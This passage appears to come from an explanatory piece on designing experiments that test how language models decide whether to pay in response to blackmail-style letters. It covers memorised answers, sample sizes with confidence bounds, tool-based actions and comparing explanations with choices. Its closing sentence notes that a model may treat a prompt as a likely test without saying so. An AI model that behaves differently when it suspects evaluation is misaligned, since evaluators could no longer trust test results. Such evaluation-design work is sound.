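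A model that refuses both may still be recalling the answer, since Mythos 5 recognised the letter in a version without termites. The experimenter can ask the model in a separate conversation whether it recognises the problem, then compare results for the wordings it recognises and those it doesn't. Variants for which the remembered answer is wrong, such as the prize letter, are a stronger check.

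The number of samples matters because models usually choose their words partly at random. If a model refuses to pay in all 10 samples of its response to a letter, its true rate of paying could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. With 100 refusals out of 100, the limit falls to about 3%, and with 1,000 out of 1,000, to about 0.3%. These limits apply only to the wording tested. Fifty samples of each of 20 wordings would therefore be more informative than 1,000 samples of one, because a single phrase such as "known for honesty" might be determining the answer.

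The model should also have to act, for instance by using a software tool to approve or decline a transfer, and the prompt should not mention decision theory. Many models that handle money will instead refer the request to a person or report it as fraud. Experimenters should count these responses separately from refusals, because the model hasn't decided whether to pay. Asking the model for probabilities in separate runs would show whether it believed the notice.

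A model's explanations become useful once they can be compared with its choices. If the explanation describes comparing policies, for example, the model should pay in response to the prize letter when the prize is large enough. If the explanation stays the same while the choices vary with the wording, the experimenter should trust the choices. Some wordings should resemble a routine task and others an exam question, since a model may respond to a prompt as a likely test even when its output doesn't mention one.
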